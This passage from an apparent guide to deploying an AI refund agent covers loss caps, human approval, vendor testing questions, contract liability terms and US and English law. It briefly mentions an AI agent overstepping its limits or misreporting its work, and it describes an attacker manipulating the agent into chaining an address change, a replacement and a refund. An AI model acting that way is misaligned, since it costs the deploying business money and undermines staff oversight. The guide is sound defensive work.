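Some advisers would require approval more often. Cragg wants a person to approve anything irreversible, including payments and messages to outsiders. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis by an international law firm, recommends human review of any action that can have legal, financial or regulatory consequences. Read literally, both rules would require an employee to approve every refund. The cap and the one-day hold address the same concern with less work, because they make small refunds reversible. For messages, the shop could let the agent fill in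 a fixed template and require approval for anything else.

Whether an agent should take an action without approval can depend on how often it does so, because one mistaken email affects one customer but 10,000 affect the whole business. The company should therefore limit how often the agent may act alone.

### Where a maximum is hard to set

A payment cap doesn't prevent data leaks, but limiting how many orders the agent can open reduces the number of people affected. An agent that can open 60 orders an hour, one at a time, can expose at most 240 customers' details in four hours, while one with the support team's shared login might export every customer's details. No system limits how much harm each leak can do. One address could be that of a customer hiding from a violent former partner, and the shop can't delete a copy that someone else holds. The best protection is to remove any details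 the agent doesn't need for its task.

Permitted actions can also combine into something the shop would never allow. *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, an article by the English law firm Bristows, notes that a customer service agent may make refunds, order replacements and change account details. An attacker could persuade such an agent to change the delivery address, send a replacement jacket there and refund the original. Each step looks normal, and the refund cap doesn't count the value of the replacement. A limit on the total value given away per order would prevent this, but the shop would have to anticipate the combination to set one.

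The agent can also make promises. Thoughtworks explains that under US agency law, a company may be bound if its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for it. An agent called "Refund Manager" that writes from the shop's email address could plausibly give customers that impression. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, also recognises that software can form contracts without a person reviewing each step. A promise of a $500 credit might therefore cost the shop money even if the agent has no tool for issuing credits.

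If the shop runs several agents, it needs a loss limit for the whole group as well as for each agent. If ten refund agents each have a $24,000 maximum and the same faulty update affects them all, the shop could lose $240,000. If the agents share a login, each one also gets every permission that any of the others needs. *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Stoel Rives, warns that shared credentials magnify the risk.

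Waiting is still the better choice for actions whose possible harm a company can't limit or estimate. The shop can let its agent make small refunds today but allow only people to have bulk access to customer data until the evidence improves.

### What to ask a vendor and what to test

A vendor's answers can't replace the shop's own limits, but they help it choose a product and decide how closely to watch it.

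| Question for the vendor | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly did you test? | The model version, settings and kinds of tools that the shop will use |
| How often did attacks succeed? | A rate for attackers who adapt, with the number of attempts and the agent's success at ordinary work |
| Who outside the company checked? | The tester's name, and what the tester wasn't able to examine |
| What has gone wrong in use? | When each incident began, when someone noticed and when it stopped |
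| What records can we get? | Every tool call and approval, and how long the vendor keeps them |
| How will you tell us about changes? | Notice in advance, and time to test before switching |

Vendors may offer an audit report instead. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to give customers its latest security audit reports on request, up to once a year. The reports cover the design and effectiveness of its security controls. They are worth reading, but a vendor can protect its customers' data well and still sell an agent that sometimes does things it wasn't authorized to do.

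The shop should test its limits itself. It can try a refund of $101, a second refund on the same order, a refund to a different card and a 61st refund within an hour. It should send these requests directly, using the agent's credential but not the model. If the shop only asks the agent to break the rules, the test may pass because the model refused, even though the payment system would have allowed the refund.

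The shop also needs to measure the four hours in its calculation. A manager could plant a harmless but suspicious refund on an ordinary working day and time how long staff take to notice it and cut off the agent's access. Korman points out that OpenAI had all the logs it needed and still missed what its agents were doing, so he thinks the real test is whether a company would catch a problem. Cragg adds that staff should check the agent's account of its work against system records the agent can't alter.

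Bristows suggests a trial period, with success measures agreed by both sides, before the company commits to a long contract. The trial should include difficult customers as well as ordinary returns. A trial can't guarantee later performance, but it lets the company leave cheaply if the agent does badly.

### When to test again

The tests a company has to repeat depend on what has changed.

| Change | What to test again |
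|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Whatever depends on the model's judgement, including correct refunds, resistance to manipulation, requests for approval and promises to customers |
| New harness, tool or connected service | The same behaviour, plus the technical limits |
| New permissions or a new login | The technical limits and the maximum loss |
| More agents or more refunds | The total limit, and how quickly staff notice a fault |
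| No known change | A small fixed set of cases, at regular intervals |

The last row is there because the vendor may not announce every change. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed it to update its services and required it to give notice when an update materially reduced what the services could do. An update that made a model more persistent might let it do more but also make it more likely to work around a limit, so the shop might get no notice under that clause.

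If the vendor offers a fixed model version, the shop should use it and move to a new one only after testing. The shop can also lower the cap when it switches. With a $25 cap for the first week, the agent in the example could lose at most $6,000 in four hours, and staff would have time to compare its decisions with those of the old version.

### What the vendor's contract leaves with the deployer

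OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf. Customers must set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and monitor their accounts. If a payment goes wrong, they have to take it up with the bank or payment provider. If the shop builds an agent on OpenAI's model, the services agreement makes the shop solely responsible for how it uses the model's output.

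Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly leave the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose and where a person should review it. The table compares the main limits with those for Google Cloud's preview products, which Google hasn't yet released for general use.

| Vendor | Most it will normally pay | Outside claims it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
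| Anthropic | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property |
| Google Cloud, preview products | $25,000 or the limit in the main agreement, whichever is lower | None |

The OpenAI limit comes from the May 2025 agreement, which makes exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, records the same exceptions in a version dated 1 January 2026. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Google Cloud's *Service terms* add that customers shouldn't normally use previews to process personal data, which rules previews out for most refund agents.

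Suppose the shop pays its lab $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. If an agent with an employee's authority loses $1.2 million, the shop could recover at most $24,000, or 2 per cent of the loss. With the $100 cap, the agent could lose at most $24,000, and the shop could recover all of it. But in either case the shop would first have to show that the lab had broken the contract, and an agent's mistake may not be enough.

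Bristows explains why it is difficult under English law to hold a supplier liable for an agent's mistake. A supplier usually promises to develop the agent with reasonable care or in line with good industry practice, but doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Even if the customer can show that the supplier broke that promise, it must also prove that this caused the particular mistake, which is hard because an AI system may not behave the same way twice. The customer still has some chance, because English courts are reluctant to read a contract in a way that leaves the supplier's main promise almost empty. It is unclear how they would treat a broad disclaimer for an agent that works with little human oversight.

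A specific statement in the product manual may help the shop. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation. If the manual says that an agent can't use the network by default, but it can, the shop has a clearer complaint than if the agent merely made a poor decision. The limit on damages would normally still apply.

Some terms expose the customer to further costs. Anthropic's require the customer to defend it against outside claims over use that breaches its Usage Policy. The 12-month limit doesn't cover that duty, or Anthropic's own duty to defend customers against intellectual property claims. A company that skips human review where the policy requires it could therefore owe Anthropic far more than it has paid in fees. According to PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, the software company Docker has broader terms,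 which disclaim liability for an agent's actions even if they were foreseeable and make the customer defend Docker against resulting claims.

Large customers may be able to negotiate a higher limit, approval points, help with investigations, and the right to see logs and suspend the agent. Clifford Chance warns that older contracts often include no investigation help, log access or right to suspend. National Law Review suggests also asking the vendor to cover claims caused by inaccurate outputs. A refusal can still lead to a discussion of how to detect errors or add human review. A small shop buying a standard product will probably have to accept the vendor's terms. Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer more over time, as they did with cloud software.

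### What the law leaves with the deployer

No single law covers agents, as Venable's *Agentic AI Is Here* (2026) points out. Consumer, privacy and contract law apply depending on what the agent does and whom it affects. Davis+Gilbert's *Agentic AI in Advertising* (2026) predicts that regulators will treat an AI system's decisions as the company's own, even if no one at the company intended them.

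Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred companies that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 316*, so a shop could still argue that its agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the vendor was partly to blame. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence anyway.

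Vendors may share more of the liability than their contracts suggest. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday, which supplied AI screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. As Thoughtworks stresses, the court has not found that Workday discriminated or is liable. The case also concerns hiring, so it offers little help to a shop that has lost money on refunds.

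A deployer that ends up in court will need to show that it took reasonable care. The shop's records of the limits it set on the agent, its own attempts to break those limits and how quickly staff stopped the agent would be useful evidence, provided the shop made the records before the loss.
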